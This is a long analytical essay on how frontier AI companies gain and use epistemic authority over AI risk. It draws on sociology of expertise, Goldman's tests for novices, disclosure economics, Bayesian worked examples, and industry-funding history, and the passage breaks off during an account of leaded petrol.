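# How AI companies gain and use epistemic authority over questions of AI risk

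## What it means for AI companies to be the experts on AI risk

A few companies, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also run many of the tests for dangerous abilities in their own models, write up the results, and advise legislators on how to respond. Outsiders who want to know whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon often get their first answer from the company that sells it.

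A company has epistemic authority on a subject when people accept its judgement because of who it is, without checking it themselves. AI companies may have gained this authority because they know more than anyone else. They may also control who can examine their systems, or publicly distinguish real experts from everyone else, a practice sociologists call boundary-work. One way companies use their authority is to set standards. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) describes OpenAI's safety policy as an influence on other developers' standards, and OpenAI justified parts of that policy by pointing to similar documents from Meta and Anthropic. A further question is how this authority affects outside assessment and regulation, since outsiders depend on the companies for much of what they know.

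How an AI company gained its authority on AI risk, how it uses that authority, and whether it is right about the risk are separate questions. A company could earn its authority through good research and then use it to block a sensible law. Another could be right about the risk despite having done little to earn its authority.

### Being believed, knowing, and having the right to decide

Expertise depends on what a person knows, not on whether anyone listens to them. In *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, Croce starts from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition of an expert as someone who holds more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can work out answers to new questions in it. Croce imagines a Professor Ivory Tower, a prominent expert in quantum mechanics who shares nothing with colleagues and has no students. She has expertise but no epistemic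 authority. A student who has taken one undergraduate course on northern European literature can have authority without expertise, because a friend who knows nothing about Baltic writers will accept the student's word, even though the student couldn't produce a new finding in the field.

A safety researcher whose results are never shared outside the AI company is in the professor's position. An executive who repeats a researcher's results to a parliamentary committee may be closer to the student.

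Legal authority is the entitlement to decide, which is separate from being believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a doctor's diagnosis, which gives the patient a reason to believe something, from a directive such as a 55 mph speed limit, which gives drivers a reason to act. A driver who thinks 55 is far too slow for an empty highway still has to obey the limit, but needn't change their mind. The patient believes the diagnosis, but the doctor can't order them to take the pills. An AI company facing a legislature is in the doctor's position, since legislators may believe what it says about risk but don't have to do what it recommends. Over its own models, the company usually has both kinds of authority, because it judges the risk and also decides whether to release them, unless a law restricts that decision.

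According to Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority*, a 2012 book by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, someone who treats another person as an authority lets that person's belief replace their own reasons instead of adding it to them. By this standard, a regulator defers to a company if they read its test results and stop looking for other evidence, but not if they read the results alongside three other sources.

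Some philosophers define epistemic authority as something an institution must deserve. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026), a paper about who gets to judge users' relationships with chatbots, holds that real epistemic authority needs grounds that justify the deference. It uses the term "institutional advantage" for cases where an institution relies instead on its infrastructure, its market position or its power to shape the evidence. The distinction is fair, but it's an awkward starting point because whether AI companies deserve to be believed is in dispute. In the descriptive sense, AI companies have epistemic authority if people believe them. This definition lets us observe that a committee took a company's word and argue separately about whether it should have.

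### The companies, their documents and their testers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI models as those that perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A frontier AI company is a firm that trains such models or substantially extends what they can do. A business that builds a customer-service tool on someone else's model doesn't qualify.

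When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports its tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that people choosing a model commonly rely on these results instead of running their own tests, partly because reading a result takes no computing power. This reliance is the most ordinary form of epistemic authority, and it doesn't require people to be gullible.

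A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all call for stronger security and tighter controls on a model's release once it reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Under these policies, the company sets the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it, and chooses the response.

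A first-party evaluation is a test that the model's maker runs or reports. A third-party evaluation is one that some other body runs, with or without the maker's cooperation. *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses a finer scale, on which testers working under contract to the developer are "second-party" and only independent testers are third-party. The difference matters because an outside tester can depend on the developer in many ways. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, set three conditions for independence:

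- The evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure.
- They have the means to run the tests and to repeat them.
- Their institution can keep the work going over time.

Taking part in a test doesn't guarantee any of these. Singapore and the United Kingdom led a 2025 joint exercise by several governments' institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for it and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model.

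Governments have tried to gain their own knowledge of AI mainly by setting up bodies that test models. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 because, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, governments needed to develop their own technical expertise to act responsibly in such a new field. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has £66 million a year and tests leading models before and after launch. In one type of test, people with limited training attempt potentially harmful tasks with a model's help, and staff measure how much the help improves their results. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute also works with developers to strengthen safeguards based on its findings. Brundage and colleagues report that the British institute and its American counterpart have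 found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

The AI Security Institute doesn't license anything, though. It says its tests are "not 'government safety certificates'", never endorses a model as safe, and keeps some results private because they contain sensitive material. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to compel access to models and relies on the companies' goodwill. Other governments can also interfere. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, then dropped the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

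### A short timeline

- **February 2019.** OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, and at first withheld the full version, citing the risk of misuse.
- **May 2023.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, cites the subcommittee's hearings that year as a place where AI companies argued for rules under which firms evaluate and manage the risks of their own AI. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies in July, and several large US technology companies formed the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that comments on policy.
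- **November 2023.** The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **September 2023 to May 2024.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks, in that order. By the count of Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these efforts to manage risk remained voluntary.
- **July to December 2025.** The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, California enacted SB 53 and New York enacted the RAISE Act. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) treats all three as routes for reporting requirements on developers.
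- **October 2026.** The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans to develop best practice jointly with the companies. The institute added that it was not seeking to impose requirements on them.

Over these seven years, governments began to ask for some of the statements that companies had been making at their own discretion, though the companies still write most of them.

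### What the companies know that others don't

Information asymmetry means that the company knows facts about its product that regulators and outside researchers cannot see. Bengio and colleagues list the main ones: what data the company trained the model on, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private, including security and protecting intellectual property. Secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on data the company had no licence to use. Outsiders can't solve the problem by building their own copy, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

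Companies' information advantage over regulators is greatest for models they use only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem. To show that a law covers a model, a regulator may need to know how much computing power went into training it, what it can do and who uses it. But the regulator has no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law covers the model.

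A company can have private facts about its models without understanding their risks. Bengio and colleagues stress that developers can't always predict what behaviours will emerge in training or explain why a model produces a given output, and that pre-release tests often fail to predict real-world behaviour. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 sources published after release, most of them by third parties, and found that the third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. Only the developers could report with authority on where the data came from, what the model cost and who did the content moderation. In interviews, developers said they gave these disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell the product or a rule required them. The study left out dangers such as biological weapons, so it doesn't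 show that outsiders also do better work on those.

### Two starting positions

One view is that the people who build these systems know most about them and should be heard first. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) argues that developers have more technical skill than the people and businesses who use their models, and more information about how the models work. Developers can also act on what they find by changing the training data or teaching the model to refuse certain requests, which users cannot do. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which disagrees with them, some scholars of regulation go further and argue that leaving companies to identify and reduce the risks is the only realistic strategy, because the private sector has so much more expertise and money than the state. On this view, regulators who discount what the companies tell them will know less and regulate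 worse.

The opposing view is that the companies have the most to gain from how questions about AI risk are answered. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which the firm that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also racing to release it, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early. Bengio and colleagues add that much of the harm would fall on third parties, which weakens a company's incentive to look for it. These problems can arise even when a company acts in good faith. The Knight essay draws on the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who argued in 2009 that firms lack independence and represent few people beyond their economic stakeholders, and so are unlikely to write standards that serve the common interest "even if they are sincere about self-regulation". It also cites the legal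 scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that a company's routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants it to notice.

An AI company might play down a danger to avoid delay and regulation. It might also play one up, since a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, and a danger that only a few firms can manage is an argument for letting only those firms build the product. So an outsider can't tell just from a company's stake in the matter whether it is overstating or understating the danger.

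Both positions accept that the companies hold facts nobody else has. *From Turing to Tomorrow* makes the case for the builders by comparing them with ordinary users, and that case would be much weaker if the comparison were with a skilled outside team that had full access. Brundage and colleagues make roughly this point when they observe that company statements draw on insider access but lack credibility, while outside assessors tend to be credible but lack access. They propose giving auditors confidential access, though several of them work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, so they have a stake as well. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the knowledge can leave the company, or whether others can benefit from it only by believing the company.

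### The kinds of evidence

Eight kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Several come from other industries, and few measure the companies' authority directly.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sociological and formal theory | How a group could win belief, and when believing it makes sense | It can't show how often this happens in AI |
| Chemical companies' archives | What managers knew in private while saying something else in public | Lawsuits brought many of the files to light, so the worst cases are over-represented |
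| Comparisons of industry-funded and independent studies | How far results differ with the source of the money, across many studies | A gap doesn't reveal its cause, and medicine may be a poor guide to AI |
| Counts of research and funding | Who produces the work and who pays for it | A large share of the papers doesn't prove influence, or error |
| Company documents | What a company chose to say, and when | They don't reveal motives, or whether practice matched the words |
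| Surveys and interviews | Whom people say they trust | People may defer to someone else when they have a decision to make |
| Outside tests of company claims | Whether a particular claim holds up | Testers often see only what the company lets them see |
| Legal texts | What companies must hand over, and to whom | The wording doesn't show whether companies comply or whether regulators check |

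## Theories of how experts win authority and when to believe them

To gain authority, experts have to persuade others that their knowledge bears on the question and that they have more of it than their rivals. Sociologists have studied how experts do this. Philosophers and economists have studied when people should accept a claim they can't check, and how much weight they should give it.

### Drawing the line around science

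Philosophers of science long looked for a property that distinguishes science from other ways of gaining knowledge. Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory is one that data could, in principle, refute. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead asked how scientists draw the line in practice, when jobs, money or influence depend on where it falls. Scientists do boundary-work when they attribute selected characteristics to science's methods, values or practitioners to exclude some other activity from science. They have many characteristics to choose from, and some of them are in tension. Science is both theoretical and empirical, for example, so scientists can stress whichever contrasts better with the activity they want to exclude.

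Gieryn's main case is John Tyndall, who succeeded Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and spent much of the later nineteenth century campaigning for public support of science. Clergymen and engineers made this harder. Clergymen had strong influence over education, and when cholera or cattle plague struck, the government would ask the Church of England to call a national day of prayer. Engineers had built the railways and the telegraph, and many Britons thought they had done it without help from scientists.

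When Tyndall argued against the clergy, he described science as empirical, useful and free of emotion. He encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for one hospital's patients and then compare its death rates before and after, though nobody ran it. When he argued against the engineers, he described science as theoretical and above mere usefulness. He told an audience in Glasgow that a brewer had learned from experience "the conditions, not the reasons, of success". He also compared asking for the practical value of research to asking for the practical value of Homer's Iliad.

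These two portraits conflict, which Gieryn explains by the different purpose each served. Usefulness was a good argument against prayer but a weaker one for government grants, because William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often replied that the industrialists who profited from useful research could pay for it. The campaign seems to have helped, and by 1914 civil research received £2 million of public money, 3.6% of all civil spending. But when Tyndall, as scientific adviser on lighthouses, argued for more fundamental research, the Board of Trade sided with its engineers, who already held high office and had built the lighthouses. He resigned in protest in 1882.

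The second case comes from Edinburgh in the early 1800s, where anatomists faced a rival who also claimed to be a scientist. George Combe was a phrenologist, which meant he judged people's character from the bumps on their skulls. The public widely regarded phrenologists as scientists until at least 1820. Combe told audiences to observe nature and judge phrenology for themselves. The philosopher William Hamilton, who sided with the anatomists, replied that the public was too ignorant to see the finer points. When Hamilton's brain measurements contradicted a phrenological claim, Combe said that phrenology was an "estimative" science and didn't need exact measurements. The anatomists' description of science won. Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused to let him form a phrenology section. Physiologists later adopted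 some phrenological ideas without accepting phrenologists as scientists.

In the third case, scientists already had authority and money and wanted to keep the government from controlling their work. Officials in the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet military was benefiting from openly published American research. In August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering conference. The next month, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that university research produces basic knowledge and that the harmful leaks came mainly from equipment sales and espionage. It concluded that the government should leave nearly all scientific communication alone. The panel also told legislators that America's technological lead rests on basic research, and hinted that they were underfunding it. Gieryn observes that the panel sharply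 separated basic from applied science when arguing against government control, but blurred the distinction when discussing funding.

Each case illustrates a different use of boundary-work. Tyndall wanted to gain authority that others held, so he sharpened the contrast with them. The anatomists wanted to keep authority to themselves, so they defined a competitor as a fake. The academy panel wanted to protect scientists' autonomy, so it blamed harm on people outside science.

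People can win authority this way and still be right and sincere. The anatomists, for example, were right about skulls. Gieryn writes that no one can accuse any of the three of "bad faith", because science really is both pure and applied, and each side chose among true descriptions of it. Likewise, evidence that an AI company does boundary-work would show only how the company seeks authority.

### Science made for regulators, and kinds of expertise

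Tyndall was arguing about science in general, while the tests in a system card serve the narrower purpose of supporting a decision about whether to release a product. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about the scientific advisers of US regulatory agencies, the science and law scholar Sheila Jasanoff called work of this sort regulatory science. Academic researchers can choose questions they expect to answer and wait for the results, but regulatory scientists have to answer the question a law or an agency gives them, usually by a deadline and often with limited data. Much of the work comes from the companies whose products are being assessed, and a lot of it never appears in a journal. Scientists also agree less about what makes a good study, so an interested party can more easily attack one it dislikes.

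In an earlier article, *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (1987), Jasanoff showed that agencies, industries and scientists fight over whether to call a question "science" or "policy", because the label determines who gets to answer it. Many questions in AI safety frameworks are part science and part policy. Testers can measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, but measurement can't settle how much help is too much, because that depends on what risks people are willing to bear. A company that puts both questions into one technical standard makes the policy decision as well as the scientific one.

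In *The Fifth Branch*, Jasanoff found that advisory committees worked best when scientists and officials negotiated the line between science and policy, rather than keeping the two strictly apart. Jasanoff argues that committees should aim for "serviceable truth", knowledge that meets scientific standards well enough to support a decision, without leaving people exposed to a danger while everyone waits for certainty.

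The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans thought their colleagues were so absorbed in how people win recognition as experts that they had stopped asking who really is one. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) they distinguished contributory expertise, enough knowledge to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, enough to hold a serious conversation with the people who do it. Neither requires a credential. One of their examples is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, where radioactive fallout from Chernobyl landed on the hills in 1986. Government scientists badly underestimated how long the contamination would last in upland soil and paid little attention to what the farmers knew about the land and how sheep graze it.

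An engineer who trains frontier models has contributory expertise in training models. Judging whether a chatbot's advice would bring a novice closer to a working biological weapon also takes microbiologists, and judging whether cheap fake voices will ruin pensioners also takes people who investigate fraud. "AI risk" is therefore several subjects, and a company may know one deeply while relying on outsiders' knowledge of another. Regulators' staff could gain interactional expertise through long contact with engineers, learning enough to question them well without being able to build a model. That contact might also lead them to see things as the engineers do.

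Wynne replied in 2003 that Collins and Evans took for granted what an issue is about, although deciding this is itself a use of power. The objection has some force for AI risk. If a company's framework defines serious risk as weapons and loss of control, then experts on those subjects are the relevant experts, and nobody has to consult fraud investigators.

### What boundary-work by AI companies would look like

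If AI companies owe part of their authority to boundary-work, Gieryn's three uses of it suggest what to look for in their essays, testimony and policy submissions. A company expanding its authority would contrast people who build frontier models with people who only write about them, even on subjects such as employment, where building models isn't the relevant skill. A company shutting out rivals would call them amateurs or alarmists, or define serious safety research as research on frontier models, which the companies control access to. A company protecting its autonomy would separate the model from what people do with it, so that the blame for harm falls on users.

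Any of these statements might be true, since builders do know things that others don't and users do misuse products. A description that changes with the audience would be much better evidence, because superior knowledge alone wouldn't explain the change. The AI equivalent of the academy panel's report would be a company telling customers that it understands and controls its models, while telling legislators that the science is too young for binding rules. Even then, it would be worth checking whether the facts had changed between the two statements.

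It would count against the account if a company described its models in the same way to everyone, even when this lost it sales or invited regulation, or if it gave its harshest critics full access and let them publish whatever they found. Either would be hard to explain as a bid for authority. It would also count against the account if legislators believed companies that drew no such contrasts just as readily as companies that did, because boundary-work would then not explain why legislators believe a company.

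A critic can make this theory immune to evidence by reading a company's support for regulation as an attempt to write the rules and its opposition as an attempt to escape them. Anyone using the theory should therefore say in advance which behaviour would change their mind. For outside testing, a reasonable rule is to ask who picks the testers and who decides what they may publish. If the company does both, it is mostly relying on the testers' credibility, and if it does neither, it has given up some control.

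Critics do boundary-work too. A professor who calls company research "marketing" and university research "independent" is attributing selected characteristics to each, though the professor may be right.

### Five tests for a listener who can't check

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice should do when two people who both claim expertise disagree. Goldman's novice has no opinion on the subject, or none worth relying on, and so can't judge the experts by whether their conclusions sound right. That leaves five sources of evidence: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of the two experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Each leads to a somewhat different answer when the expert is a company judging its own product.

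Arguments help least when their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. A senator, for example, can't judge whether a virology test was hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability. But a listener who can't follow the details can still learn from how a debate goes. If one side answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. This test requires an opponent who has seen the same evidence, and companies seldom face one on questions about an unreleased model. Goldman also warns against giving much credit to a quick and fluent manner, since well-coached witnesses have that too.

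Agreement among experts counts only so far as they reached their views separately. Goldman shows this with a ratio that measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim H. Write X for "the first expert believes H" and Y for "the second expert believes H". Then

$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

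The last fraction measures how much the second expert's agreement adds. If the second expert is just as likely to agree with the first when H is false as when it's true, the fraction equals 1 and the agreement adds nothing. This holds for a disciple who always copies the guru, and for someone who copies 40% of the time whether H is true or false.

Agreement among several AI companies that a threshold is safe is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if they took the threshold from one another, and OpenAI has cited rivals' documents in support of its own. Goldman adds that two people in one field often share an influence even when neither has influenced the other, and AI companies hire from the same small pool and use many of the same tests. But they also compete, so they have good reason to notice each other's mistakes. If one company's own experiments confirm a rival's unwelcome finding,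 that is fairly strong evidence for the finding.

Credentials and ratings are the next kind of evidence, and many company researchers have excellent ones, which counts in the companies' favour. But a doctorate certifies that someone has mastered a field's methods, and the methods for measuring catastrophic risk from AI are unsettled. The published verdict on a model also comes from the firm, whose executives may have overruled the researchers who hold the credentials. The AI Security Institute, the nearest thing Britain has to an outside appraiser, declines to certify models as safe.

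Goldman's rule on interests is that if one expert has a clear bias, the other has none, and there's no other reason to prefer either, the novice should trust the unbiased one more. He cites a comparison of economic studies of new cancer drugs, in which 5% of company-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of nonprofit-sponsored ones. A company judging its own model has a clear bias. But the rule applies only when the experts are otherwise equal, and with AI they usually aren't. An outsider with no stake and no access may know so little that the company's opinion is the better guide, even after allowing heavily for its bias. Outside critics may also have a stake, such as a book to sell or a grant to renew.

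Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but on the day anyone can see whether it was right. After enough correct predictions, a novice who has learned no astronomy can conclude that astronomers know something. AI companies build this kind of record when they forecast their next model's abilities or say that a safeguard will stop a certain misuse.

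Track records are much less informative about rare disasters. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, five years would still pass without one 77% of the time, so a company that had called the risk negligible would probably look right. Warnings are just as hard to judge. A company that warns of a danger, adds safeguards and sees no disaster may have prevented one or raised a false alarm.

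Goldman's conclusion is mixed, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic about whether assessing the experts reliably leads novices to better-justified judgements. Goldman also imagines two experts, but on many questions about a frontier model, a legislator hears from only one party that has the facts.

### What silence gives away

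Economists have argued that a listener in this position is better off than it seems, because a seller who hides bad news reveals it by doing so. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist who sells sealed boxes of apples, each holding between zero and 100. The seller can't lie about the number, and customers know that the seller knows it. If a box has no label, customers should conclude that it's empty, since with even three apples the seller could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. Customers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

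In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but can't misreport them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer does best to be extremely sceptical, and the salesman does best to respond by revealing everything.

Applied to AI, the argument is that if everyone knows a company tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, and the system card leaves out the result, readers should assume the result was bad. The company can foresee that, so it publishes the result. A law against lying would then be enough, and regulators wouldn't need to compel disclosure.

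The argument is good, but it depends on readers knowing what is missing. In Grossman's example, customers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom's argument needs a buyer who can detect withholding, and in another version of his model the salesman reports the favourable data and withholds the rest. An AI company can run hundreds of tests in-house, and outsiders have no list of them. Ronald Dye's 1985 study of disclosure by company managers showed that when some sellers might not have the information, sellers with bad news can stay quiet and pass for ignorant. An AI company with bad news can also cite security as its reason for silence. The theory predicts that sellers will disclose everything voluntarily, but in ordinary markets they don't, and the reasons are a central question in Dranove and Jin's 2010 review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

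Grossman describes a second mechanism, for qualities that are too hard to verify. Buyers can't easily inspect how well a car is built, but they can see when it breaks down. A seller of well-built cars can therefore guarantee them against breakdown, and buyers suspect a seller who offers less than a full guarantee. An AI company could accept liability for harm its models cause. This might work quite well for leaked data or bad medical advice, but it would work badly for a catastrophe, because the guarantee is worth no more than the company's assets.

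### How much a clean test or a warning should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much the result depends on knowing what a company would have reported. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 new models (20%) are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones.

Suppose the company runs the test once and will publish whatever it finds. The test wrongly clears 40 of the 200 dangerous models and rightly clears 720 of the 800 safe ones. A model with a clean result therefore has about a 5% chance of being dangerous (40 out of 760), down from 20% before the test.

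Now suppose the company runs three independent tests of the same quality and publishes one clean result if it gets any. A dangerous model fails all three tests only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so about 98 of the 200 dangerous models produce at least one clean result. So do 799 of the 800 safe ones. The risk that a model with a published clean result is dangerous is now 98 out of 897, or about 11%. With ten tests to choose from, it would be 18%, close to the 20% risk before any testing. The published result looks the same in all of these cases, and nobody has lied.

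| What the company publishes | What outsiders know about its practice | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 20% |
| One clean result | It ran one test and would have published either result | 5% |
| One clean result | It ran three tests and publishes a single clean one if it has any | 11% |
| One clean result | It ran ten tests and publishes a single clean one if it has any | 18% |
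| Three clean results | It ran three tests and publishes everything | 0.3% |
| One clean result | It ran three tests and publishes every clean one it has | 78% |

The last row shows the reasoning of Milgrom's sceptical buyer. If outsiders know that there were three tests and that the company would have shown every clean result, they can infer from a single clean result that the other two tests raised a flag. A list of planned tests, filed before the company runs them, would give outsiders much of what they need to know to make this inference.

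The same calculation can be applied to silence. If outsiders know that a company ran one test and publishes only clean results, they can infer from its silence that the test raised a flag, and their estimate of the risk rises to 67%. If they think there's only an even chance that the company ran the test, the same silence raises their estimate to just 29%. This difference illustrates Dye's point and gives a company a reason to keep its testing programme vague.

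Unlike the tests in the example, real tests often aren't independent. Three tests by the same team may all miss an ability that the team doesn't know how to draw out of the model. If the three always agreed, picking the best result would leave the risk at 5%, but three clean results would provide no more evidence than one.

Company warnings need the same treatment. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a company warns about 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It then warns about 160 dangerous models and 80 safe ones, so a warning raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 67%. If the company gains from alarm and warns about 40% of safe models, it warns about 160 dangerous models and 320 safe ones, and a warning raises the probability only to 33%. The warning is then much weaker evidence, but it would be worthless only if the company warned about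 safe and dangerous models at the same rate.

A warning is more credible when it loses the company money. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, and a company that loses money by warning does so for only 40% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones. If it warns about a model, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 91%. Its silence is weaker evidence of safety, lowering the chance only to 13%. Lawyers and historians similarly give extra weight, as a rule of thumb, to statements that hurt the person making them.

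In practice, outsiders don't know which sort of company they are listening to. Someone who thought the false-alarm rate equally likely to be 10% or 40% should put the risk at 44% after a warning. Outsiders can correct for a company's bias only if they have some idea of its direction and size, which they can get by comparing what the company says about models with what people later learn about how dangerous those models were.

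### How honest researchers can add up to a biased field

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how an industry can mislead a whole field even when every researcher in it is honest. This requires researchers who disagree about methods, a system that rewards productivity, and a funder who chooses whom to support.

Their example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. These come before most heart attacks, so in the 1970s it seemed plausible that suppressing them would save lives. Bernard Lown and his colleagues at Harvard cautiously limited treatment to high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular beats went away, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less. Drug companies funded the quicker method. When Winkle found signs of deadly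 side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth used the same methods before and after he took industry money, but the money helped him publish a great deal, write textbooks and sit on advisory panels of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the chance of dying. Estimates of the deaths range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

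To answer the objection that the money must have swayed the researchers, at least unconsciously, Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation in which it can't. Twenty simulated scientists choose between giving no drug, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. In each round they run trials of whichever option they think is better, share results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their methods differ, and some overestimate the drug's success rate. From time to time a newcomer replaces a scientist and copies the methods of an existing one, most likely someone productive. Industry then pays for extra trials by scientists whose methods overestimate the drug's success rate.

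Industry funding made the group of scientists less likely to settle on the better treatment, and the effect grew with the amount of funding. The sponsored scientists produced more of the evidence that everyone else relied on, and they trained more of the next generation. When all the scientists used equally accurate methods, funding had no such effect, because industry could not choose whom to fund based on differences in accuracy.

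Holman and Bruner added to their model a public funder that supported the most productive scientists. This made the outcome worse, because industry had already made the scientists it favoured productive. The public funder improved the outcome only when it ignored industry-funded trials in choosing whom to fund. In an earlier paper, *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (2015), they found that a single dishonest agent who never gives up a bias can keep an otherwise honest community from ever converging on the truth.

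AI safety research seems to meet the conditions. Researchers disagree about how to measure danger, and a short automated test is much cheaper than a long study of what people do with a model. Companies can offer grants and early access to models, and the access may be worth more than money to a researcher who can't get it elsewhere. A company that prefers quick, tidy tests, perhaps for good engineering reasons, could make them the normal way to study risk without anyone asking for a particular result.

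A simulation like this shows that the effect can happen, but gives little evidence of how large it is in AI. Holman and Bruner also assume that the drug is the worse option. If a company's favoured method were the accurate one, the same selection would bring the field to the truth faster. The direction of any bias is also uncertain, since a company that gains from alarm might fund the people whose methods find the most danger.

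Integrity rules don't solve the problem, because nobody has broken any. Beyermann, in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, suggests that drug approval rules do limit it, because they narrow the range of methods researchers can use and so leave industry less to choose from. A required test for AI models might work in the same way, but if the test were bad, everyone would make the same mistake. Much would then depend on who writes the test. When drug manufacturers held a conference on how the FDA should evaluate heart-rhythm drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it.

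## Company archives from the chemical industry

Lawsuits, leaks and government archives have made public the internal papers of several chemical companies, so historians can compare what managers told one another with what they told the public. Leaded petrol is the most useful case for thinking about AI, because for about forty years American officials relied largely on one industry-funded scientist to tell them whether it was dangerous.

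### How leaded petrol reached the market

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Doctors had long known that lead is poisonous and builds up in the body. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces the early warnings through letters in the US National Archives. In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. An official there suggested an investigation, but the director of the division that would have run it objected that it might take a year and recommended getting the data from industry. In December, the Surgeon General, who heads the service, asked DuPont's chairman whether the companies had considered public health. Thomas Midgley,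 the GM chemist in charge of the work, replied that they had considered it very seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, under contracts that gave the bureau less and less freedom to publish its findings. The first, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 GM gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had just set up to sell the additive, asked for the right to approve manuscripts, and the bureau agreed. Its staff also wrote "ethyl" in place of "lead", even in letters to each other.

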